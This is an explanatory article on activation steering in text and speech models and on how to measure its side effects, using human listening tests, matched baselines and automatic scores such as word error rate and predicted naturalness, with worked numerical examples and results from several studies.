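# Measuring collateral damage from activation steering with human perceptual tests

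## Activation steering and the damage people can see or hear

Activation steering changes the output of a neural network, such as a chatbot's answer or a synthetic voice, without retraining the network. A program adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's internal state as it generates, which moves the output towards a trait such as anger or sadness. Steering often changes other things as well. Text can become hard to follow, and speech can sound less natural or even lose words. Such harm is called collateral damage, as distinct from the target effect, which is the intended change. Much of the damage affects qualities that only people can judge, and audio engineers have long experience in collecting such judgements.

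### How a steering vector works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. Each layer updates the list, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. A token's activation at a given layer is its list of numbers at that layer.

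An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in space. Just as three numbers locate a point in a room, four thousand locate a point in a four-thousand-dimensional space with the same geometry. Many traits, such as sentiment or politeness, seem to correspond roughly to directions in that space, an idea researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. If anger has a direction, moving an activation along it should make the output angrier.

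Researchers usually find the direction by taking a difference of means. They run examples with and without the trait through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one group's average from the other's. Anything else that differs between the groups also ends up in the vector, so the choice of examples matters. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoEmo*, built vectors for emotional speech by pairing emotional and neutral recordings of the same speaker, with the same words where their data allowed it, to minimize differences in voice and wording.

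Suppose that activations had only three numbers. Two angry sentences give (2, 1, 5) and (4, 3, 3), with an average of (3, 2, 4). Two neutral ones give (1, 2, 1) and (3, 2, 3), with an average of (2, 2, 2). The steering vector v is the difference, (1, 0, 2). During generation the program replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. If h is (1, 2, 2) and α is 2, then h' is (3, 2, 6), and the remaining layers carry on from there. A strength of zero leaves the output alone, and a negative one pushes away from anger. The number α means little apart from its set-up. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered every layer of a text model with strengths up to 0.35, while Wang and colleagues steered two or three layers of a speech model with strengths up to 6.

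Adding a vector also changes the activation's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In the example, the length rises from 3 to 7. Many methods therefore rescale the result by multiplying h' by the old length over the new one, here 3/7, which gives roughly (1.29, 0.86, 2.57). This restores the original length and keeps the new direction, but it also shrinks the second number, which the vector had not changed, from 2 to 0.86.

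That side effect of rescaling may matter in real models. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compared six steering methods on seven language models. Simple classifiers could recognise sentiment, toxicity or truthfulness about as well from an activation's direction alone as from the whole activation, and hardly better than chance from its length. The length therefore seems to carry little of the trait, which favours rescaling. At high steering strengths, however, strict rescaling could sharply raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Letting the length grow a little cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with almost no change in the target effect. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that when the length is fixed, a strong trait leaves less room for the other information in the activation.

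### The parts of a speech generator

Many current text-to-speech systems chain three components. A language model reads the text, often along with a short recording of the voice to imitate, and produces speech tokens, which are codes for short stretches of speech. An acoustic decoder turns the tokens into a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. The decoder is usually a flow-matching model, which starts from random noise and refines it in small steps. A vocoder then converts the spectrogram into a playable waveform. *FlexiVoice* (2026) uses this design, and *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* (2026) uses a variant that generates continuous values instead of tokens. A steering vector can be added to either the language model or the decoder, since both are stacks of layers. Wang and colleagues steered the language model, while *EmoSteer-TTS* (Xie, Yang and colleagues,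 2025) steers the decoder.

Wang and colleagues tested whether emotion in CosyVoice2's speech comes from its language model or its decoder. They gave one component an emotional reference and the other a neutral one, then compared the loudness curves of the resulting speech across emotions. The curves varied more when the language model received the emotional reference, with an agreement of 0.31 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.74 when the decoder received it. This suggests that the language model sets most of the melody and timing, while the decoder mainly renders the sound. The division is not absolute, since Xie and colleagues shifted the perceived emotion by steering decoders alone.

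### Why steering spills over

In the three-number example, wordiness might also have a direction, say w = (0, 0.6, 0.8). An activation's wordiness reading is its dot product with w, found by multiplying the two number by number and adding the products. The reading is 2.8 for the original activation, (1, 2, 2), and 6.0 for the steered one before rescaling, (3, 2, 6). The steering was meant to add only anger, but it also raised the wordiness reading because the anger vector has a component along w. In general, steering changes the reading by α times the dot product of v and w, which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular.

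*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses "collateral damage" to mean this internal shift, measured as the average squared change along all meaningful directions other than the target. The shift can make the output worse but doesn't always, so its size doesn't measure the damage a reader notices.

Better vectors could reduce the overlap but not eliminate it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that a space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more independent traits than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap.

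In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how common spillover is across 67 behaviours in three language models. They steered one behaviour at a time, at strengths that kept the text coherent, and had another language model score every output on all 67. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a reliable side effect. The typical effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007, so the effects do not come from simply disturbing the model's activations.

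The same data show that overlap matters less than the geometry suggests. Similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. It is a limited predictor because it is the same in both directions, while side effects often differ. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the text disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which a steering vector could still induce an unwanted behaviour after its whole component along that behaviour's direction was subtracted. Presumably the later layers mix traits that were separate at the layer where the vector was added.

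Large edits also do harm by pushing activations outside the limited region they occupy in normal use. Training has fitted the model's later layers to that region only. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens as steering strength grows. The tendency towards the target trait at first rises almost in a straight line, then flattens out. The model's ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer is best near zero strength and declines from there. Past a certain point, extra strength adds little of the trait but still reduces coherence. The paper illustrates the end state with an invented restaurant review that begins "food food wonderful ???", which is positive in tone but useless as a review. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) lists repetition and lost fluency among the symptoms when activations drift from their usual length or direction.

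Small pushes would avoid this region, but they are often not enough. According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), the added vector often has to be about as long as the activation, or longer, as in the three-number example, where the addition has a length of about 4.5 and the activation a length of 3. Damage can also begin well before collapse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison in which every increase in strength made the model worse at following instructions, with every steering method tested.

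### Damage in a text and in a voice

Diallo and colleagues steered texts towards six emotions and asked 190 people to rate the results. As the steering strength for disgust rose from zero to 0.35, the average comprehensibility rating fell from 5.83 to 2.77 on a scale from 0 to 7. The rating was still 5.70 at a strength of 0.15, so almost all of the fall came after that point. Readers also perceived spillover between emotions, finding texts steered towards anger more disgusted as well.

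Steering can change the content of a text in unwanted ways even when the sentences remain clear. In response to one prompt, about a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about spaghetti and meatballs, board games and television comedies. With moderate steering towards anger, it wrote about children who wear the same clothes every day and a mother who washes by hand because she cannot afford a machine. Diallo and colleagues describe style as a filter that leaves the facts alone, but here the steering also made the family poor.

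In speech, the most obvious damage is that the words become unintelligible. Xie and colleagues used a strength of 2 in their main tests and found that speech could become unintelligible at values such as 3. Wang and colleagues report stable quality up to 4.5 and occasional loss of intelligibility towards 6. Only Xie and colleagues first scale their difference vectors to a standard length, so these figures do not show that one method is safer. Both teams rescale the activation after the edit, so rescaling does not prevent this damage.

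### Perceptual quality and the blind test

Lost words are easy to measure, because a program can transcribe the speech and count the errors. Steered speech can also keep every word but sound flat, hoarse or oddly hurried. These qualities are perceptual, so measuring them means finding out what people notice and how they judge it. An instrument may predict those judgements, sometimes very well, but its result is wrong if it differs from a representative group of listeners' judgement of whether a voice sounds natural.

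Listeners who know which sample comes from the new system tend to hear what they expect of it. In a blind listening test, they therefore rate or compare samples under neutral labels, usually in random order, without knowing how each one was produced. In a double-blind test, the person running the session does not know either.

Audio engineering needed listening tests because the amount of physical error in its products no longer predicted how much error people would hear. A codec, the software that compresses sound into formats such as MP3, discards most of the data in a recording. This works because a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch and time, and a good codec puts its errors where the music will cover them. Two copies of a song can therefore get the same score from a meter that measures only total noise, yet sound very different. If the added noise is 13 decibels below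 the music in both copies, it is a plain hiss when spread evenly but can be almost inaudible when shaped to follow the music.

Loudspeakers posed a related problem. Every loudspeaker departs from perfect reproduction in dozens of measurable ways, the room adds more, and designers cannot tell from any single laboratory measurement which departures listeners will mind. Listeners' opinions are unreliable when they can see the loudspeakers, because they tend to prefer the sound of a large, expensive cabinet. Engineers therefore began hiding the loudspeakers behind a curtain.

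The developer of a steered voice, like the designer of an audio codec, knows exactly what the edit is but not whether anyone will hear damage from it. The codec designer can play the original recording next to the compressed copy. A voice steered to sound sadder has no such original, because nobody recorded the sentence in that tone. The unsteered version is not an equivalent reference, since it differs from the steered one in emotion as well as in any damage.

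## Defining damage and choosing what to compare

Steering is supposed to change the voice, so a test that only detects a difference between steered and unsteered speech can't show damage. Testers have to decide which differences count as harm before they hear any output. Otherwise, they can easily judge slow speech more favorably in their own system than in a rival's.

### Three lists to write first

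A test plan can sort attributes into the target effect, those that must not change, and those that may change within limits. Each attribute needs a measure and a threshold. For example, the plan could require that at least 70% of listeners pick "sad" from a list of five emotions, because "the voice should sound sad" is too vague to fail.

The target needs an upper limit too. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) describes a text by its scores for attributes such as reading difficulty, formality and length, each from 0 to 1. It represents a request as an arrow from the original text's scores to the desired ones. Suppose a user wants a text 0.3 harder to read and no more formal, but the model makes it 0.5 harder and 0.4 more formal. The extra 0.2 in difficulty lies along the arrow, and the paper calls it miscalibration. The 0.4 increase in formality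 is a side effect, because it lies at right angles to the arrow. Lowering the steering strength corrects an overshoot, but removing a side effect may require a different vector.

Lists of what steering must not change tend to be too short. Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* offers a template with three levels, applied to chatbots steered to refuse fewer harmless requests. First, the chatbot should remain fluent and good at unrelated tasks. Second, it should still refuse harmful requests, which is the behaviour closest to the target. Third, it should still refuse them under unusual conditions, such as prompts written to trick it. For a voice steered to sound sad, the words should stay intelligible and the sound clean. The speaker should still sound like the same person, and not frightened or ill. All of this should hold for long sentences, phone numbers and cheerful texts.

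Steering can easily damage abilities that the chosen tests don't cover. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose steering strengths that kept the estimated loss on three knowledge and reasoning tests within 3 percentage points. With the same settings, accuracy on school mathematics problems, which this limit did not cover, fell by 10 points on average, although only 14 of the 56 individual results showed a statistically clear drop.

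### When a sad voice slows down

A voice steered to sound sad often becomes slower and quieter. Slowness can be the target, damage or an acceptable side effect, depending on the purpose. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues, 2026) steered speech models to talk more slowly, so slowness was the target. In a railway announcement, it would be damage. In a sad voice, some slowness is acceptable because sad people talk that way. In *AlbEmo*, a dataset of Albanian sentences spoken in seven emotional styles including neutral, the sad recordings are on average the longest, softest and lowest in pitch.

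Human recordings can also supply the limit. The sad recordings in *AlbEmo* last 3.7 seconds on average, and those in the shortest style, fear, last 2.8. Neutral recordings must average at least that long, so sad speech was at most about a third longer than neutral speech. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, steered Moshi, a model that can listen and talk at once, while it read out emotionally neutral sentences. Steering towards sadness increased the average length of voiced sound by 81%, from 1.98 to 3.59 seconds. The comparison is rough because the languages and the measures of length differ, but 81% is far more than a third.

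Steering towards happiness in Kuli's experiment also lengthened the speech, to 3.04 seconds, even though happy speech isn't expected to be slow. The increase was about two thirds of that under sad steering. Four random vectors left the length almost unchanged, so much of the slowness seems to come from pushing this model along emotional directions in general. Sad steering also doubled the proportion of wrong words, from about 25% to 51%, which counts as damage whatever effect was intended.

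An automatic emotion score can't answer the question. The classifier Kuli used gave the steered clips a higher probability of sadness (0.65) than real sad speech (0.45). It also classifies silence as sad, so Kuli scored only clips with at least 1.5 seconds of voiced sound.

Quietness is easier to deal with. *The Contribution of Sound Intensity in Vocal Emotion Perception* reports that loudness alone cannot change which emotion people hear in a voice, though it adds to the emotion's strength. If a tester turns the sad clips up to the level of the neutral ones, the clips should therefore sound less sad, but still sad. If they no longer sound sad at all, the steering did little more than lower the volume.

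A similar check works for speed. Software can stretch the unsteered recording to the length of the steered one without changing its pitch. If listeners find the stretched recording as sad as the steered one, the steering has added only slowness. If they find the steered recording less natural than the stretched one, it has a flaw other than its speed. Verdini and colleagues compared their slowed and quickened voices with stretched recordings, and the steered voices got better automatic naturalness scores in five of six cases.

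A plan for the sad voice might then look like this, with invented limits:

| Attribute | Role | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Target | At least 70% of listeners pick "sad"; no more intense than acted sad speech |
| Length | May change | Up to a third longer than unsteered |
| Loudness | May change | Within the range of acted sad speech |
| Wrong words | Must not change | At most 1 percentage point above unsteered |
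| Speaker's identity | Must not change | Listeners match the voice as often as they do unsteered clips |
| Hoarseness, noise | Must not change | No worse than unsteered |

Kuli's sad voice would fail on length and on wrong words.

### What to compare the steered output with

**The unsteered baseline** separates damage from faults the model already had. Moshi got about a quarter of the words wrong without steering, partly because Kuli ran a compressed version. Only the 27 percentage points that steering towards sadness added to this error rate count as damage.

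**A second unsteered sample** shows how much the output varies without steering. Generative models usually pick each token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often, and the random seed determines the picks. With another seed, the same model may read the same sentence with different pauses and intonation. Averages over many clips barely change. In *TAPD* (2026), one unchanged speech model's average quality scores ranged only from 3.45 to 3.48 across five seeds. Single clips can differ far more. *Can we reconstruct a dysarthric voice with the large speech model Parler* (2025) found that the model's intelligibility and the speaker it sounded like varied even when the description of the voice stayed the same.

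A listener who compares one steered clip with one unsteered clip hears both the random variation between samples and any damage from steering. Giving both clips the same seed doesn't remove this variation, because once steering changes one token, every later token is drawn in a different context. Testers can instead include pairs of unsteered clips with different seeds for comparison. If listeners report a clear difference in naturalness in 30% of those pairs, then 35% for the steered pairs is little evidence of harm. Automatic measures also vary with the seed. In *Antalia-2 Mini* (2026), the report on a small Turkish speech model, only one of 14 changes of settings tested with three seeds changed the proportion of wrong words by more than changing the seed did.

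**A random vector of equal length** shows whether any vector of that size would do the same harm. If so, the remedy is weaker steering. In Kuli's test, 21% to 29% of words were wrong with the four random vectors, close to the 25% without steering, so the harm came from the emotional directions, not the size of the vectors. Studies rarely have raters judge this control, but the 20 raters in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) also scored speech steered with randomly chosen features.

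Random vectors are a weak baseline, however. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of a random push falls in directions that have no visible effect on the output, so a steering vector of the same length can disturb the model much more. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) adjusted each random vector's strength until it changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. The steering vector scored 4.23 on their measure of resistance to flattery. None of the 320 random vectors scored higher, but the top 5% scored above about 2.35, more than half the steering vector's score.

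Matching the random vector to the steering vector by the disturbance it causes is the fairer way to test whether the target effect depends on the direction. Matching by length is more useful for measuring damage, because matching the disturbance would equalise part of the damage itself. Both tests need more than one random vector. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random vector lowered the story feature under study by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths.

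**A prompt that aims at the same effect** shows how much of the damage comes from the requested effect itself, whatever the method. A chatbot can be told to write sadly, and a speech model can be told to speak sadly or given a sad recording to imitate. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports an average coherence score of 49 for steered text and about 88 for prompted text. Prompting does damage too. In *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), one small model's coherence score fell from 92 to 85 when it was told to follow formatting instructions. Chang and colleagues also found that prompted rewriting has large side effects. A model asked only to make a text harder to read often made it more formal as well.

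A gap like the one Bas and Novak found is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the trait each method produced, because a method that barely changes the text will usually leave it coherent.

### Comparing at equal effect

Suppose two methods make a voice sadder. Listeners report whether each clip sounds sad and rate its naturalness from 1 to 5. The figures are invented.

| Strength | Method A: heard as sad | Method A: naturalness | Method B: heard as sad | Method B: naturalness |
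|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4.5 | 10% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 20% | 4.4 | 40% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 40% | 4.0 | 60% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 60% | 3.2 | 75% | 3.1 |

Method B sounds more natural than method A when both make the same share of clips sound sad. At 40%, B's naturalness is 4.2 and A's is 4.0. At 60%, which A reaches only at strength 3, B's is 3.8 and A's is 3.2. A study that tested only strength 2 would find A more natural, 4.0 against 3.8, but only because A has a weaker effect at that strength, making 40% of the clips sound sad.

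Matching the size of the push doesn't solve this, because two pushes of equal size can still produce different amounts of sadness. Researchers can express the size as a fraction of the activation's length, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does, or as an angle, as Nguyen and colleagues do. Both are still better than comparing raw values of α.

Verdini and colleagues compared ordinary steering with clamping, matching the two methods by their effect. Ordinary steering adds the same push at every token. Clamping sets the activation's position along the speed direction to a fixed value, so it stops pushing once the voice has reached the requested speed. At one strong setting for slow speech, ordinary steering broke down on all three models. One model failed to stop talking in 92% of its attempts with ordinary steering but always stopped with clamping. Judged on that test alone, clamping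 would always be the better choice.

They then compared the rules at the same resulting speed instead of the same setting, with targets of 1.25 and 0.75 times normal speed. For each model and rule, they tried several strengths, interpolated to find the one that hit the target, and tested it on 20 new sentences in five voices. At these moderate speeds, the better rule depended on the model.

Researchers can also hold the damage constant and measure the effect. Heyman and Vandeputte did this for three character traits in the model Qwen2.5-7B, comparing two kinds of steering vector. At a coherence score of 80, the difference-of-means vector produced more of the traits than a vector trained on example answers (74.8 against 69.5). At the higher coherence that prompting achieved, the difference-of-means vector produced less (34.8 against 51.8). Because the better vector depends on the coherence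 level, a test needs several strengths rather than a single matched pair.

The strengths should come from a pilot that uses different material from the main test, because otherwise the chosen setting will partly reflect lucky samples. Raj froze every choice and then repeated the measurements on new questions. Of the 24 settings that had seemed to lose at most 1 percentage point, only nine still met that limit and kept their effect. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did. Some of the failures at the 1-point limit may be due to the small number of questions rather than real losses.

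### Choosing which side effects to look for

Human raters can judge only a few attributes before they tire, so testers need a way to choose them. Ong and colleagues' study of 67 behaviours in three language models can help. Its main result is a cross-effect matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. To fill a row, they steered at five strengths and generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength. Each cell holds the average change in the measured behaviour's automatic grade per unit of steering strength.

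The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is measured than on which is steered. The measured behaviour alone accounted for 34% to 49% of the variation in size, while the steered behaviour alone accounted for 5% to 15%. Some behaviours change no matter which one is steered. In the smallest model, six of the nine strongest side effects were changes in how often the answer gave examples or volunteered suggestions. A single pattern, from elaborate to terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in all three models. Anyone testing steered text should therefore check whether it has become wordier or terser, even if the target has nothing to do with length.

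Asymmetries like the one between thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty are common. Among pairs of behaviours where steering either one clearly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A tester who knows that a "warm" vector makes text less precise therefore cannot conclude that a "precise" vector will make it colder, and needs to check each vector separately.

Measuring a full matrix took about 128,000 answers per model, so Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast it from unsteered text. Since plain overlap can't capture asymmetry, they used ordinary text to estimate a table of numbers W that describes how an activation changes over the next few layers, and a direction r from which a later layer's activation reveals the measured behaviour. The forecast is

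predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

Swapping the two behaviours changes both v and r, so the forecast can differ between the two directions. Among the largest predicted effects, its sign was correct in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecast was worse at finding the largest effects than a simple ranking of behaviours by how much they usually move.

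These results can guide what people should judge, but they do not replace human judgement. One of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the automatic grades, and the ratings matched the grades well enough to meet the study's own standard on only four. The behaviours are also all properties of text. For a voice, a tester could build a much smaller matrix by steering towards a few emotions and measuring pitch, speed, loudness, wrong words and similarity to the original speaker. Raters would then judge the attributes that changed. The tester would still have to add qualities that lack a good automatic measure, such as hoarseness, by hand.

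### Sampling prompts, voices and seeds

A side effect can appear only on prompts that can elicit it. If all the prompts are about sorting algorithms, for example, nobody will notice that a chatbot's replies have become less tactful. Ong and colleagues therefore used prompts from six kinds of situation, including coding, creative writing and emotional support. They took the prompts at regular intervals from a longer list instead of using their own judgment to pick them.

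For speech, the things to vary include the emotion and length of the text. Wang and colleagues found that instructions to speak with a given emotion worked less well the more that emotion clashed with the words, so a test of sad speech should include cheerful and neutral sentences as well as sad ones. *GEPARD* (2026) describes a speech model whose main failure was on prompts of one or two words. The model got under 4% of the words wrong on a widely used test set, but that set has no prompts shorter than three words.

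The test voices should not be ones used to build the steering vector. Kuli estimates that about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotion vectors came from the speakers they had in common, so a vector partly reflects the speakers it was built from and may work better on their voices than on others. Verdini and colleagues tested only on voices they had not used to build theirs.

Each sentence needs several seeds because some failures are occasional, and hand-picking samples hides them. If a steered voice garbles one clip in five, a random sample of ten clips has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of containing no garbled clips. But if the developer makes five clips of each of ten sentences and puts the best clip of each on a demonstration page, a sentence is spoiled only when all five of its clips fail. That happens about once in 3,000 times, so the page has a 99.7% chance of containing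 no garbled clips. Chang and colleagues measured the effect of such selection in text. With the same model throughout, keeping the best of many attempts reduced the error, while rewording the prompt did little.

The remedy is to choose the sentences, voices and seeds in advance and keep every clip that results. A listening test should also report separately how many clips are too broken to rate because they are silent, endless or cut short. Raj did this for answers that never ended, after having to drop 12 of 288 sets of answers from a comparison because each contained at least one. All the endless answers came from one model under steering, so the comparison left out some of the worst damage.

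## What automatic scores catch and miss

A thorough test of a steering vector can involve dozens of settings and thousands of clips or texts, far more than people can rate, so developers rely heavily on automatic scores. Each common score detects one or two kinds of damage, and steering can cause damage that they all miss.

### Wrong words and changed voices

The word error rate is the number of words that a speech recogniser's transcript replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number of words in the intended text. If the text is "the train to Leeds leaves at nine" and the transcript reads "the train to leads leaves nine", one word is replaced and one is dropped out of seven, so the rate is 29%. The replaced word is the recogniser's error, since "Leeds" and "leads" sound alike, and comparing the rate with the unsteered baseline cancels most errors of this kind. A recogniser can also identify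 a slurred word from the words around it, in which case the score doesn't reflect the effort a listener has to make.

Speaker similarity scores use a neural network that converts each recording into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for recordings of the same person. The score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3). A drop in the score suggests that the steered voice sounds like someone else, but it may also reflect the emotion, because people's voices change when they shout or cry. The score can also stay high when a voice becomes flat or robotic.

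In one experiment, Wang and colleagues steered the language model and the decoder of CosyVoice2 at the same time, on sentences from IEMOCAP, a collection of two-person conversations. The word error rate was 6.7% without steering and stayed between 5.7% and 6.9% up to a strength of 2, which gave no warning of the jump to 20.9% at 2.5. Speaker similarity had already fallen from 0.888 to 0.845 at a strength of 2, and it reached 0.801 at 2.5.

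Word error rate is a weak guide to how good speech sounds, unless the speech has broken down completely. *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis* (2025) found only moderate agreement between word error rate and listeners' ratings.

### Predicted naturalness

Naturalness predictors are supposed to fill that gap. The best known, UTMOS, is a set of models trained on English clips and listeners' ratings of them. It predicts how listeners would rate a new clip. The score of its successor, UTMOSv2, varies between runs on the same clip, so *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) averaged five runs. Because the output looks like a mean opinion score (MOS) but doesn't come from listeners, *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) recommends calling it "predicted MOS". It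 also warns that many predictors work only on speech like their training data.

Steered speech is often unlike the data automatic scorers were trained on. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) used UTMOS to score recordings of Japanese people speaking English. Less proficient speakers tended to get lower naturalness scores, even though all the speech was human. The same paper cites reports of low scores for laughing and whispering, so a vector meant to make a voice whisper could lower the score even when it worked as intended.

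Automatic predictors can also be unreliable when the language or dataset changes. *Layer-wise Analysis for Quality of Multilingual Synthesized Speech* (2025) compared several predictors and found none that was consistent across languages. *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis* reports that UTMOS did notably worse on a second collection of rated speech than on the one that supplied its training data. Even with familiar languages and datasets, most predictors do poorly at ranking good systems against each other, as *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) notes. This seriously limits their use in steering tests, which usually start from a good system and look for a modest loss in quality.

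The predictors also respond weakly to prosody (the melody, rhythm and emphasis of speech). *Prominence and Boundary Strength Modulation in Speech Synthesis* (2026) gave speech models labels for which words to emphasise and where to break phrases. The labels changed the speech but not its UTMOSv2 score. The scale also looked odd, since human recordings averaged only 3.02 out of 5 and the synthetic voices about 2.9.

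In the most detailed audit, *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of error in synthetic speech, had three linguists check each of 860 clips, and compared the linguists' verdicts with the scores of four predictors. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 is the maximum, UTMOSv2's agreement with the linguists was 0.39 for unsuitable speed, 0.31 for inserted glitches, 0.00 for wrong sounds, and −0.06 for emotion that clashed with the words, such as a euphoric voice announcing the death of a dog. None of the four predictors reliably detected wrong sounds, stress on the wrong syllable, misplaced phrase breaks or unsuitable emotion, though the emotion result rests on only 46 clips. One predictor's score for production quality was higher when one speaker's voice faded into another's.

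Bamgbose and colleagues deliberately inserted fairly obvious errors, so the predictors may do even worse on the subtler errors that speech systems make on their own. The results suggest that a predictor will detect crackle or a badly distorted tempo in steered speech, but will probably miss misplaced pauses in a sad voice.

In conversation, predictors can even give higher scores to speech that people rate lower. *Conversational Speech Naturalness Predictor* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) compared UTMOSv2 and an older predictor, NISQA, with human ratings of synthetic conversations and found slightly negative correlations of −0.19 and −0.18. The predictors seemed to score formal speech higher, while people found chatty speech more natural in a conversation. In a second set of recordings, the UTMOSv2 score of the worst utterance correlated positively with the ratings, at 0.31, presumably because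 a badly broken utterance lowered both.

Predictors for emotional speech may soon improve. In one track of *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (2026), teams had to predict listeners' ratings of the quality and emotion of clips from 13 emotional speech systems.

Language models that accept audio are an alternative, but they fail in other ways. Bamgbose and colleagues tested four. Gemini 3.5 Flash's naturalness ratings responded to five of the ten kinds of error when it had the transcript and to none without it. A description of the ten kinds helped it find wrong sounds and wrong stress without a transcript. But when the researchers asked for ten separate scores, two of the four models gave nearly every clip full marks. Before relying on such a model, a tester can insert a few errors and see whether its scores drop.

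### A bad voice with good scores

The main listening test by Wang and colleagues shows how much damage the automatic scores can miss. CosyVoice2 spoke sentences from IEMOCAP with mixtures of emotions. The researchers first asked for the mixture in words, either plainly ("Say it in a blend of happy, sad, and angry emotions") or with a percentage for each emotion, and then added steering to these instructions. A classifier estimated the probability of the target emotion, and 10 to 13 people rated naturalness from 1 to 5.

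| Setting | Target emotion | Word error rate (%) | Speaker similarity | Rated naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.197 | 6.70 | 0.888 | 3.94 |
| Steering, α = 3 | 0.228 | 5.86 | 0.891 | 3.72 |
| Steering, α = 5 | 0.253 | 6.27 | 0.890 | 3.91 |
| Plain instruction | 0.280 | 2.41 | 0.874 | 3.88 |
| Plain instruction, α = 3 | 0.316 | 2.38 | 0.872 | 2.18 |
| Plain instruction, α = 5 | 0.349 | 2.70 | 0.870 | 2.54 |
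| Percentages | 0.258 | 2.85 | 0.876 | 4.06 |
| Percentages, α = 3 | 0.313 | 2.51 | 0.876 | 3.40 |
| Percentages, α = 5 | 0.343 | 3.78 | 0.873 | 3.15 |

Adding steering at a strength of 3 to the plain instruction lowered listeners' naturalness ratings from 3.88 to 2.18, even though the target emotion became more probable and the word error rate and speaker similarity hardly changed. Of the nine settings, this one had the lowest word error rate and the worst naturalness. The plain instruction by itself cut the word error rate by almost two thirds, but listeners rated the result no more natural than before.

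The ratings are rough because the panel was small. The table also gives no margins of error, and naturalness recovered to 2.54 at a strength of 5, where more damage would be expected. If the raters' personal averages for a setting have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, an invented but plausible figure, then the average of ten raters has a standard error of 0.8/√10, or about 0.25, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.36. The recovery of 0.36 could then easily be chance, but a fall of 1.70 is too large for that. The same instruction also did badly with steering on a second dataset, CREMA-D, where naturalness fell from 4.11 to 3.38 at a strength of 3 and to 3.00 at 5.

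Elsewhere in the study, naturalness held steady or rose. Adding steering at a strength of 3 raised the score of IndexTTS2, a speech model with a built-in emotion control, from 4.05 to 4.66 on CREMA-D. In a separate test where the emotion clashed strongly with the words, steering alone at a strength of 6 raised CosyVoice2's score from 4.22 to 4.40. Naturalness seems to suffer mainly when CosyVoice2 is given both steering and written instructions. Perhaps the combination produces too much emotion, but the study did not test that.

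Wang and colleagues summarise the results more favourably than the table warrants. Their claim that steering alone maintained or improved naturalness on CREMA-D and reduced it slightly on IEMOCAP is fair, since no rating changed by much more than 0.3 points. They also write that adding steering to the existing controls brought gains "without degrading quality in general". This holds for IndexTTS2, whose rating never fell by more than 0.09 points, but six of the eight CosyVoice2 combinations were rated 0.66 to 1.70 points less natural than the instruction alone.

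Automatic scores also shaped the method before the listening tests. The researchers chose which layers to steer so that the word error rate would rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points. For the layers they picked in CosyVoice2, the highest strength that met this condition was 4.5, which is also the upper end of the range they call stable. The range therefore seems to be based on intelligibility, measured without instructions. The setting that listeners rated 2.18 is well within that range.

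### Perplexity and fluency in text

For text, the cheapest check is perplexity. Developers often give the steered text to the unsteered model and record the probability p that it assigned to each of the n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Garbled text has high perplexity because the unsteered model would rarely generate it.

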